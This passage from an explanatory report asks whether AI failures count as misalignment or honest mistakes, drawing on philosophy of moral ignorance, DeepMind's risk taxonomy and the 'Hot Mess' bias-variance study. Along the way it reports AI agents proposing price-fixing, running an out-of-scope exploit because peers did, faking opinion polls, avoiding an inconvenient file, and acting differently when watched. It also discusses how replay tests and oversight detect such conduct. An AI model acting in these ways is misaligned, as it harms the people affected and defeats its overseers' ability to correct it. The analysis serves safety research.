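Explaining competition law to these models wouldn't help much, because they already knew enough of it to object. The trainer has to get a model to stick to its initial judgement when the task becomes difficult, perhaps by rewarding it for accepting a lower profit. TechRepublic suggests that the deployer is partly responsible if it gives an agent a hard business target and no effective way to object. The owner of the vending machines could let the agent report that it can't meet the target legally, and could then lower the target.

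## Whether moral ignorance excuses a well-meaning agent

Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing even though it judged it to be wrong. Other agents do wrong while believing they are doing right, and philosophers disagree about whether people who do this deserve blame. The disagreement is partly about whether someone with false moral beliefs lacks knowledge or lacks concern for others, and the answer also affects how we should classify an AI's moral errors.

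### The slaveholder and Huckleberry Finn

*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999) describes a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells people, makes them work without pay and separates families when it suits him. Everyone there agrees that it is bad to be a slave, as it is bad to be ill, but it has never occurred to anyone that owning slaves might be wrong. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman, 2011) adds that ancient slavery did not depend on thinking the slaves inferior, since they had lost a battle and in principle anyone might have ended up in their place. The lord therefore has his facts right and is wrong only about morality.

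Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, makes the opposite mistake. He is helping Jim escape from slavery and thinks of this as stealing from Jim's owner. He decides he ought to turn Jim in, but can't bring himself to do it when he gets the chance. Arpaly, in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, reads Huck as responding to Jim's humanity, although he never concludes that helping Jim is right.

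If the lord's beliefs excuse him, we also have to decide what Huck's beliefs do to the credit he seems to deserve.

### Tracing blame back to a knowing wrong

Rosen accepts that slavery was wrong in Sumer. He asks whether the lord is blameworthy, which is a separate matter, since a kleptomaniac who steals a chocolate bar also does wrong and may not deserve blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Michael Zimmerman first put forward the argument in 1997, and Rosen developed his own version. It goes roughly like this:

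1. Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. She is to blame for poisoning him only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply choose what to believe. Anne is therefore to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away the label.
3. If she didn't realise that she should keep the label, then she threw it away in ignorance too. She is to blame for that only if she is to blame for this earlier ignorance, so we have to go back another step.
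4. The search ends only at an act that Anne did while fully aware that she shouldn't. If there was no such act, she is blameless.
5. The same applies to ignorance of right and wrong.

The lord's ignorance doesn't seem to come from any earlier wrong he knowingly did. He thought about morality as much as people normally do, and nobody offered him an argument against slavery. Rosen says only "a moral genius" could have seen that a practice everyone accepted was wrong. He compares this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which any rational being could in principle have proved, though we don't blame the great mathematician Gauss for failing to prove it.

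Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the fifth step and tentatively extends it to ignorance of what one has most reason to do. His earlier notes describe Bonnie, who takes a taxi that had stopped for somebody with two children in the rain. She knows she has no right to it but doesn't much care. Rosen suggests that not caring is itself a kind of ignorance, because Bonnie doesn't know how much other people's rights matter. If so, nearly all bad behaviour would come from ignorance, and most of it might be blameless.

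Most philosophers think an argument with this result must be flawed. Harman points out that not knowing something is different from having a false belief about it. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that the white powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway, she doesn't know that she is poisoning him, but she is obviously to blame. (Mythos 5 was in a similar position when it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real.) The argument also doesn't excuse a doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies, because she never believed she could skip the check.

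Another objection comes from Michelle Moody-Adams, who noted that practices like slavery benefit the people who fail to see anything wrong with them. These people may avoid finding out because they don't want to know. William FitzPatrick argued that people can also be to blame for reaching false moral views through arrogance or laziness, even if they don't realise they are being arrogant or lazy.

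Harman accepts much of this but doubts that false moral views always come from bad thinking. She imagines a businessman who worries when his brother calls his methods ruthless, talks it over with him at length, and still concludes that ruthless methods are good for the economy. His belief is false but would justify his conduct if true, and he reached it without carelessness or self-deception. In this report's terms, he would be making an honest mistake, unless a mistake about morality can't be an excuse.

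### Ignorance as a lack of concern

Harman thinks the lord's moral ignorance can't excuse him. Anne is blameless because nothing she knows counts against her, but the lord knows he is enslaving people, which is enough to make him blameworthy. On Harman's view, we have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions, and we can fail to fulfil it even if we think carefully. She accepts that the lord was unlucky to live in circumstances that made him, in this respect, a bad person.

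Harman suggests explaining what the agent is to blame for with Arpaly's account, on which an act is blameworthy if it comes from caring too little about what is in fact morally significant. Somebody who hates to see others suffer has this kind of concern, called concern de re, whether or not they think of suffering as a moral matter. Harman adds that believing an act is wrong because it hurts people is one way of caring about their pain. If so, a false moral belief can itself show a lack of concern.

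Arpaly is more willing to allow that moral ignorance can be honest. She calls a belief dishonest if the person would not have held it had they cared about the right things. Her example of Solomon shows how a factual belief can go from honest to dishonest. Solomon grows up in a remote farming village, where he never gets to discuss science or philosophy with a woman, and he believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. At that stage he may be making an honest mistake. If he still believes it after studying with women at a university, he is prejudiced. Arpaly thinks many people who once believed masturbation was wrong were as honestly mistaken about it as they were about medicine, because they had never heard anyone doubt that it was wrong.

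Even so, Arpaly argues from Huck's case that honest moral ignorance is no excuse. Factual ignorance removes credit as well as blame. If I give you vitamins that I believe are poison, I deserve no praise when you get better. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huck would deserve no credit for helping Jim, because he thought it was wrong. Arpaly thinks he clearly does deserve credit, and concludes that moral ignorance works differently from factual ignorance.

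Zimmerman accepts the consequence and even holds that Huck is blameworthy. Paulina Sliwa takes a milder position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She denies that Huck deserves moral praise, because he didn't know what the right thing was and so couldn't do it intentionally.

Zimmerman's verdict is hard to believe. But someone who agrees with Rosen about the lord could still give Huck credit by arguing that blaming people who couldn't have known better is unfair, and that praise isn't unfair to anyone in the same way. They would then have to explain why factual ignorance removes both blame and credit while moral ignorance removes only blame.

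Rosen also relies on our reluctance to blame people in the distant past, but Arpaly thinks this reluctance may have little to do with their ignorance. She describes Vera, a vegan who isn't angry with her meat-eating friends, even though she believes most of them know they shouldn't eat meat and don't want to give it up. We may judge people against others of their time, or find it hard to stay angry about behaviour we expect. Either would explain our leniency towards the Sumerian lord without excusing him.

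### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and their children's well-being. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) quotes him as calling it "a fetish or moral vice" to care only about doing what is right, de dicto. Weatherson gives the example of a person who jumps into a river to save a drowning child. A good person does this for the child's sake, not because it is the right thing to do.

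If Smith is correct, giving an AI a de dicto desire to do right might seem a mistake. One could make a similar complaint about Christiano's definition of alignment, since an assistant that wants only to do whatever its operator wants may not care about the operator at all.

One reply is that a person can have both kinds of desire, and needs the general wish to do right mainly when they care about the wrong things. If a visitor to Sumer had argued that slavery was wrong, the lord's existing concerns might have given him no reason to listen, but a wish to do right, whatever that turned out to be, would have given him one.

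An assistant also has a different job from a friend. Its principal's tastes change, and she can correct its mistakes about them because it has a de dicto desire to do what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. Smith's complaint does show that this desire is not enough to make an AI good, but Christiano never claimed that it was.

### Treating moral and factual doubt differently

Weatherson uses Smith's charge to argue that moral doubt shouldn't affect our actions in the way factual doubt does. Carla is baking a cake and finds an unmarked bottle that is probably sweetener but has a small chance of being arsenic, so she should leave it out. Martha is deciding between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and is nearly sure it is permissible, and in the example she is right. Weatherson thinks she may order the steak. She has no false belief about the cow and doesn't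 undervalue it, so if she chose tofu just in case, she would be acting out of concern for morality as such.

Weatherson also argues against an obvious reason for Martha to play safe, the principle that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. If Martha is sure of this principle, and has a slight doubt about steak but none about tofu, she can deduce that eating the steak *is* wrong. Her slight doubt would become certainty, and nobody who accepted the principle could coherently remain nearly sure that eating meat was permissible. Weatherson finds this absurd, since doubt is reasonable on hard moral questions.

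Factual and moral mistakes also seem to call for different feelings afterwards. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, and the food makes her spouse ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, because he thinks fathers should do this. When they discover their mistakes, Hannah has no reason to feel guilty, but Weatherson thinks Hannibal should feel both guilt and shame.

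Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, defends the opposite view, that in one important sense what we should do depends on how probable each moral theory is. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that moral and factual doubt only appear to differ. Field considers Jackson cases, in which one of two actions is best and the other is catastrophic, but we don't know which is which. A third action is safe and slightly worse than the best. If we are unsure about the facts, we should clearly take the safe action. If we are unsure about morality, then on Weatherson's view we should take whichever of the first two actions is right.

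That advice is of little use to an AI that can't tell which option is right and could ask someone. Even if Weatherson is correct about what makes a person admirable, a trainer has good reason to make an AI cautious when it has moral doubts. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to distrust any argument that leads to a conclusion most people would strongly reject.

In a review of Weatherson's later book *Normative Externalism*, Russell (2020) suggests a middle position, on which people are blameless if they do the best they can with the evidence they have and the evidence they ought to have. This would excuse Huck if he had weighed everything carefully and turned Jim in. Russell thinks it might not excuse ancient slave owners, who could see the cruelty in front of them.

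### A failure of knowledge or of motive

The clinic's AI put patients at the bottom of the waiting list for missing appointments they had been too ill to attend. On Rosen's view, it lacked moral knowledge, so this was a failure of competence. Harman and Arpaly could say that it knew the patients were ill and didn't care enough, which is a failure of motive. Christiano classifies the case as Rosen would, but because he exempts moral errors from misalignment and looks only at the AI's motives towards its principal, the clinic. Arpaly would look at its concern for the patients.

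Rosen's description of Bonnie is a problem for the split between motive and competence. If not caring about people means not knowing how much they matter, every bad motive is also a kind of ignorance. An AI that plotted to kill everyone would merely have underestimated the importance of human life. Ana's AI, which counted the £20 she might lose as if it were £5, would also have made an error of knowledge. Harman's account has the opposite effect, because if moral beliefs are partly a matter of concern, some of what looks like competence belongs under motive.

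Anyone who uses the split therefore has to decide how to classify the weight an AI gives to other people's interests. It seems best to count that weight as part of the AI's motive. Ana's AI already knew what the ticket cost and how likely she was to want it, so more facts about her wouldn't have helped.

Arpaly's idea of a "cover belief" suggests a way to investigate such cases. Some people say that homosexuality is a disease to justify cruelty to gay people, but they don't treat people with other diseases cruelly. If somebody convinced them that it was not a disease, they would find another excuse. An investigator could test the clinic's AI by correcting the belief it cites. If it says that missed appointments waste money, the investigator can show it that the clinic always fills the gaps. If the AI was relying on this belief, it should then reorder the list. If it instead finds a new reason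 to leave the same patients at the bottom, its original reason was probably a cover.

This test resembles Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's run, but it works only if the AI's moral judgement rests on some further belief. An AI might instead hold, as a basic principle, that people who miss appointments should wait, and no fact would refute that principle.

### When an AI changes its principal's values

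A well-meaning AI can also pass its moral errors on to its principal, or help the principal make new ones. Wei Dai compared human moral judgement to a machine-learning system, which may work well in familiar situations but fail in unfamiliar ones or on inputs designed to fool it. An AI looking for ways to improve people's lives might, in effect, search for cases where their judgement fails. It could offer them something much more addictive than social media, as well as the persuasive but wrong moral arguments that worried Dai.

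Christiano described the problem in terms of preferences. People's values will change over time, people care about how they change, and an AI should help those values change in the ways people want. Dai replied that this seems to assume there are no moral truths. Mathematicians want true beliefs, and their preferences about method are guesses about how to reach them, so they wouldn't say that they merely have preferences about how their beliefs develop.

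If there are moral truths, people's values could change exactly as they wished and still end up wrong. An AI that helped them would have failed badly despite meaning well. If there are no moral truths, at least the world would suit whatever values people ended up with. Dai therefore thought Christiano's description made the problem sound easier, and failure less serious, than they might be.

For example, a user might want to discover her true values by spending ten years in a closed community that studies a single book, and ask an AI to help. Dai argued that if there are no moral truths, the AI only needs to check that she really wants to do this. If moral truths exist, it could also consider whether the method is likely to work, and warn her or refuse to help if it isn't. Even an AI that was unsure whether moral truths exist could warn her that she might get stuck with the wrong values.

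Christiano didn't think the problem was any easier without moral truths. How people want their values to change can depend on facts they don't know, so they can be wrong about it, just as they can be wrong about what they want a robot to do. Someone who believes in moral truth can also simply want their values to converge on it. If anything, Christiano expected moral truths to make the problem easier, because people could correct their errors against them. He also thought that, if there are moral truths, "what the user wants" in his idealised sense is similar to what is good. In ordinary English, he said, an assistant that is trying to get you what you want makes a mistake if it overlooks something that would completely change your mind.

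This answer works well for principals who would recognise the truth if they thought about it for long enough, but less well for Bonnie. In Rosen's story, a virus has changed her brain so that she no longer sees other people's interests as reasons to act. She still reasons very well, and she has considered the philosophical arguments for morality and finds them unconvincing. Her wishes may be just as selfish after further reflection. If there are moral truths, an AI that served her idealised wishes would be intent-aligned and would help her do wrong for the rest of her life.

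Christiano was also wary of saying that an AI "corrupts" people's values, because the word suggests an unrealistically clear line between corruption and ordinary change. He still took the danger seriously. In sketching the case for concern, he suggested that the changes within one generation might halve the value of the future if people had no reason to endorse them.

Rohin Shah thought a well-motivated AI should offer only arguments it believes are true. This rules out deliberate manipulation, but not bad arguments that the AI sincerely accepts. Dai wanted developers to make AIs at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, so that users could ask whether an argument was sound or merely persuasive. That would help only if the AI was better at judging arguments than at inventing them.

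Persuasion also weakens the test of whether an AI responds to correction. Tom can tell his AI to stop buying cigarettes because he still knows he wants to quit. If the AI had convinced him that smoking was a noble habit, he would have no complaint, and the AI would look aligned. To detect this, an investigator would need a record of what Tom thought beforehand, or the opinion of someone who hadn't been talking to the AI.

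### Repair without blame

Even among people, the duty to put something right doesn't depend on blame. Harman and Weatherson base their examples of a sexist father on Rosen's, who is called Smith. Rosen thinks Smith is not blameworthy for neglecting his daughters' education, but should still apologise and make amends when his daughters reproach him. Rosen compares him to a careful driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of his own. The driver ought to feel bad about it, and philosophers call this feeling "agent regret" to distinguish it from guilt.

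The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the dispute about moral ignorance to two conceptions of responsibility, accountability and attributability. Agents are accountable for an act if it is fair to hold it against them, which most writers think is true only if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. An act is attributable to them if it reflects their own moral outlook. Rosen is mainly concerned with accountability, and Harman and Arpaly with attributability.

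For an AI, attributability is more useful than accountability, because a trainer needs to know whether the model's outlook has to change, not whether anyone could fairly resent the model. Accountability applies more naturally to the people who made it. Zimmerman and Rosen trace blame back to an earlier act that left the agent ignorant, and with an AI, someone else usually performed that act. Anthropic, for example, chose to leave the impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. Whether Anthropic deserves blame depends on what it knew at the time, but it has to correct the model either way.

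In the clinic's case, the deployer can first try to fix the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions that explains why illness excuses a missed appointment. If the AI then treats ill patients fairly in other decisions too, it probably lacked only the moral knowledge. If it excuses the missed appointments but penalises the same patients when it allocates home visits, the trainer has to change how much weight it gives to their interests.

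None of this helps with moral errors that everybody shares. If the Sumerians had trained an AI on their own writings, it would presumably have managed their slave markets, and neither its trainer nor its users would have seen anything wrong. The slaves would have had reason to complain, but the AI would not have been working for them. A trainer can prepare for such errors only in a general way, by keeping a model's values open to revision and by listening to the people the model's decisions affect, including those it doesn't work for.

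## Two research rules for separating misalignment from mistakes

A trainer can fix an AI without deciding whether it deserves blame, but first has to find out what kind of failure occurred. AI researchers have proposed two tests that don't require judging the AI's character. One is to determine what the AI knew when it caused the harm. The other is to repeat the same task many times and check whether the AI goes wrong in the same way each time.

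### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to stop very capable AI from seriously harming humanity. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, had earlier proposed the motive-competence split. The paper groups risks by the measures that would reduce them, and those measures depend largely on who, if anyone, means to do harm.

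| Risk | Definition | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | Security, refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access |
| Misalignment | The AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | Better oversight and training, with monitoring and access control in case they fail |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer didn't intend, and the AI didn't know it would | More capable AI, no use where the stakes are extreme, automatic checks on actions, release in stages |
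| Structural risks | Harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AIs interact, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it | New norms and institutions |

An AI that runs a power grid makes a mistake, for example, if it burns out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Google DeepMind (2025) called this category "accidents" when it announced the paper. The developer's intent is the standard throughout, so an AI that knowingly sells customers insurance they don't need is not misaligned if its developer wanted it to.

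Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan. They think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause a catastrophe, because ordinary safety engineering works well when nobody is trying to defeat it. They allow for exceptions in warfare and in scientific research, where an AI might invent something terrible without realising it. They also say their four areas overlap and don't cover everything, so it would be unfair to fault the scheme for not putting every case in exactly one area. But people who use "knowingly" to decide whether an AI was misaligned need to know what the word covers.

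### What it means for an AI to know

In this scheme, an AI "knows" the reason for a harm if the reason is intrinsic, meaning that the AI could in principle predict it and that it is therefore present in the AI or its training. The AI doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

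This is much broader than the usual meaning of knowing. A lending program that rejects applicants from minority groups counts as misaligned if some part of it responds to their group, even if it has no opinion about them. Shah and colleagues also imagine a share-trading AI whose training rewards profit and punishes insider trading only when someone detects it. They still call the AI misaligned if it comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud.

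By the usual definition, the trader seems to have made an honest mistake, because it didn't form its belief to excuse what it was doing. But its training favoured the belief because an AI that holds it gets away with more fraud. The trader ended up with a convenient belief, just as it would have through biased reasoning, so there is a good case for not excusing it.

Tom's AI buys him cigarettes because its designers assumed that people choose what they prefer. It would also be misaligned if the designers wouldn't endorse that assumption once they saw its effects. This agrees with what Shah told Vanessa Kosoy about such systems years earlier.

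Most moral errors also count as misalignment. In another of the paper's examples, an AI plans a city in which every neighbourhood has the layout it considers best. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fakes opinion polls and hides complaints. The faked polls make this easy to classify as misalignment. Without them, the planner would just have a bad idea of what is good for people, which Paul Christiano would not count against its alignment. Under the knowledge rule, it would still be misaligned, because the bad idea is part of the AI and its designers wouldn't endorse it.

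The rule works best on agents that state what they know. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one of the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but added that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. Few failures come with such an admission, made before the act and without a leading question.

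### An AI that should have known, and one that avoided finding out

Suppose an inspection report describes the fault in the power line. If the engineers kept the report on paper in a van, the AI had no way to know about the fault, so its error was an honest mistake. The deployer should give the AI the records.

Suppose the report was in a folder that the AI could open but never did, so it should have known about the fault. The fault is not represented anywhere in the AI, so the reason for the harm looks extrinsic, and the burnt-out line is a mistake. But the AI's habit of not checking is part of the AI. It may have learned the habit because its training rewarded quick decisions, and no designer would endorse it, so the burnt-out line is also misalignment. The AI didn't know about the fault and it didn't check, and the classification depends on which of these we call the reason for the harm.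 Many real failures have this form, including those of the coding agents that never opened the record that would have settled their question.

In a third version, the AI sees a file named "Line 7: urgent defects" and doesn't open it, because reading it might oblige the AI to cut the power and miss its supply target. The AI still doesn't know what is wrong with the line, so under the everyday meaning of knowledge, its misalignment would count as a mistake because it chose not to look. The broader definition prevents this, because the avoidance happens inside the AI, where a probe might find a signal for how inconvenient a document is likely to be. This seems to me the best argument for the broader definition.

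The second and third AIs both leave a file unopened, so that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them. An investigator could replay the decision with a supply target so low that the AI could cut the line and still meet it. An AI that now opens the file was probably avoiding it before, while one that never checks that folder would still leave it closed.

The definition handles missing information better than missing ability. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that took a joke as serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. They call this a mistake, but knowing more about the user's surroundings wouldn't have prevented it. The AI had the text, and a better reader would have recognized the joke. If a probe could detect a trace of sarcasm in the model's activity, the reason would be intrinsic and the same advice would be misalignment. More capable models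 can predict more, so the same output is less likely to count as a mistake when it comes from them. That may be fair, since we also expect more of experts.

Long errors can also fall outside both mistakes and structural risks. An agent might spend four months planning a town's drains from an outdated flood map. That is hardly the short sequence of outputs that defines a mistake, and it isn't a structural risk either, because a single correction would have prevented the harm.

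### Who does the repair under the knowledge rule

Preventing misalignment is mainly the trainer's job. Shah and colleagues describe an ideal they call informed oversight, in which an overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced an output and always judges the output correctly. For example, an overseer might ask the AI to list its plan's main side effects and check that it isn't hiding any. If training fails, the organisation running the AI should treat it as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access.

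Informed oversight doesn't help with mistakes, since the AI has no knowledge of them to share. If it designs a chemical with a destructive property that nobody foresaw, it can't warn its overseer. The trainer can reduce mistakes by making the AI more capable, but much of the work falls to the deployer, who decides where to use it. One AI that cooled a data centre had a "shield", a separate system that verified each action before carrying it out. Shah and colleagues point out that people can look for misalignment by examining the model, but finding mistakes requires considering where it will be used.

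The grid AI that never checked its folder needs both kinds of repair. The trainer can reward it for checking, and the deployer can alert it when a report mentions a serious defect. Greater ability, the standard remedy for mistakes, would be a poor choice for the AI that avoided the file, because it would probably make that AI better at guessing which files to leave closed.

### Sorting errors by how they scatter

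Probes and informed oversight are hard to build. Running a model again to see whether it repeats an error is much easier.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted the usual picture of misaligned AI, in which a machine pursues one wrong goal with perfect consistency. Humans are the most intelligent creatures we know of, Sohl-Dickstein pointed out, and they are "a hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. On this view, an AI could be misaligned either by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no consistent goal.

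Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, set misalignment and incoherence against each other instead. They compare consistent errors to misalignment and scattered ones to industrial accidents. To measure the two, they use a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and ask it the same question repeatedly. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

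Error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

It runs from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose a café needs 20 litres of milk, and its owner tests two ordering AIs by replaying the same morning many times. The first AI always orders 16 litres. It is always 4 litres short, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 0. The second orders 16 litres in half of the replays and 24 in the other half. Its average order is right, so its bias is 0, but each order is 4 litres away from the average, so its variance is 16. Both AIs have a total error of 16, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has an error-incoherence of 1.

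### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all released in 2025, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-bench, agents tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests their code passed. Another set of questions covered AI safety, including how a model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of these safety questions differently almost every time.

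The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

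Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs working on hard problems will probably fail unpredictably more often than they pursue a wrong goal. They see this as a reason to work harder on flaws in training objectives, since they expect the errors these flaws cause to remain as models improve. They believe their tasks had no serious flaws of this kind, so the study doesn't show how large such errors would be.

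### Stable misunderstandings and unstable motives

The café's two AIs could have ordered the wrong amount for any of these reasons:

| Why the order is wrong | Litres ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI thinks "the usual" means last winter's order | 16 every time | 16 | 0 | 0 | Misalignment |
| It reads a smudged note differently each time | 16 or 24 | 0 | 16 | 1 | Accident |
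| It wants a commission from the dairy | 24 every time | 16 | 0 | 0 | Misalignment |
| It wants praise, sometimes from the accountant for saving money and sometimes from the dairy for buying more | 16 or 24 | 0 | 16 | 1 | Accident |

The measure classifies the smudged note and the commission correctly, but gets the other two cases wrong. The AI that misunderstood "the usual" is trying to serve the owner and would order 20 litres as soon as she explained. It repeats the same error because it holds the same mistaken belief each time. The AI that wants praise doesn't care whether the café has milk, but its orders vary because it keeps changing whom it wants to please.

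The score can also depend on how the evaluator defines the task. Suppose the right order is always 20 litres, but an AI orders 24 when the manager is away and 16 when she is in, and she is in half the time. An evaluator who treats all mornings as the same task will find no bias and an incoherence of 1. One who treats mornings with and without the manager as separate tasks will find a bias of 4 litres in each and an incoherence of 0. Only the second evaluator could notice that the AI behaves differently when somebody is watching.

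For harms that a model either does or doesn't do, error-incoherence adds no information beyond how often the model does them. If a model commits a forbidden act in a fraction *p* of runs, its average squared error is *p*, its squared bias is *p*², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*. Mythos 5, which went ahead with its attack in about 45% of replays at one point, would score 0.55. A model that attacked in 1% of replays would score 0.99, so its attacks would count as almost purely accidental even if they were deliberate.

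### What critics said about the study

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected, among other things, that a model with a tiny error can still get a high score, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, and that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In replies to the post, members of the research team accepted the second point. They also agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They acknowledged overstating some of the implications for alignment, and revised their blog post to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors.

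RobertM also objected that a model can be biased because it lacks an ability, rather than because it lacks the inclination to do what people want. The reply was that RobertM's word "propensity" was unclear, and that perhaps he meant "intention". If so, the objection seems correct, and it is the most serious one for anyone who wants to use the measure to classify errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all 30 attempts probably has a false belief about chemistry, but the study counts this as bias and so groups it with misalignment.

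Another objection was that the study assumes that AIs don't hide their real goals. The team answered that an AI that did so would show up as bias, since it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of an AI that schemes all the time, but one that waits for a rare opportunity would look incoherent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the main finding about long reasoning. On many questions, a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one, so longer answers would vary more no matter which model wrote them. The correlation between length and variation would still be real, but retraining the model might not remove it.

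Scatter can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, each needing its own fix. We can't tell from the score whether the cause was the smudged note or the wish for praise.

### Who does the repair under the bias-variance split

The deployer or the maker of the harness can often handle scattered errors by running the model several times and combining the results. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the café averaged 16 orders, the second AI's variance would fall from 16 to 1. This would work even for the AI that wants praise, without anyone having to find out what it wanted. But a deployer can't average 16 attempts to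 delete a database, because the first one may be irreversible.

Consistent errors are mainly the trainer's responsibility. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Neither gap is a good description of the AI that misunderstood "the usual". It may have learned exactly what its trainer wanted but lack a fact about the café that the owner could supply in one sentence.

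Repeating a task helps researchers find out whether retries will work, but they learn little from it about what the AI was trying to do. To find out what it was trying to do, they have to change the evidence the AI sees, as they did with the Claude models that attacked real systems.

### Definitions that look only at the result

Some definitions don't try to separate misalignment from mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its abilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". A propensity is more than a single bad result, but the report's example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them. The report calls the chatbot misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended".

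Nobody intended the advice about glue either. If misalignment means any behavior that nobody intended, then every arithmetic error is misalignment, although the same review discusses unreliable AI in a separate section. The review also gives a stricter definition, under which a model is misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. A reader could classify the chatbot under either definition, but only the stricter one requires evidence about its goals.

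*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the word even more broadly. It defines misalignment as behaviour that violates the values of the people affected or of society, even when the user means no harm. In one example, a robot plans correctly to pick up a bag of chips but grips it too hard and crushes the chips. The paper calls this "action misalignment" and uses "reasoning misalignment" for cases where the plan itself is bad.

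Sinha and colleagues say that alignment is about whether a robot *should* do something, not whether it *could*. By that standard, crushing the chips is misalignment only if the robot was able to grip more gently. If it has no sense of touch, the fault is in its hand. They also put giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old under a different heading, "contextual hazards", so they count a ruined snack as misalignment but not a choking risk to a child. Their division between plans and actions is still useful for repairs, because an engineer can use it to decide whether to start with the robot's reasoning or its grip.

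Großmann argues that outcomes alone can't show that a system is misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never get the chance to cause any. After something goes wrong, people can also easily reconstruct the intentions behind a system so that almost any result counts as unintended, which makes "misalignment" a catch-all explanation that no evidence could refute.

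Großmann's example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted. If Transformers later caused terrible harm, a definition based on results would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, and it is unclear how many years we should wait before deciding. Großmann would instead judge an AI against a target that people set beforehand.

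This seems right, but people often don't write down everything they want, as Liu and colleagues found. If only the written target counted, an AI could charge customers twice or crush the shopping without violating it. A better standard might be what the principal would have said if asked just before the AI acted. The café's owner would have said 20 litres and the robot's owner not to crush the chips, but nobody in 2000 would have said not to invent the Transformer.

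The question also helps identify who should fix the problem, which a definition based on results does not. If the principal had an answer ready and the AI could have worked it out, the trainer should teach the AI to do so. If the AI couldn't have worked it out, the principal or the deployer has to tell it the answer. If nobody could have given the answer in advance, as with the Transformer, there may be nothing in the AI to repair, and the people affected have to deal with the results in some other way.

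## How the law treats an agent who misreads instructions

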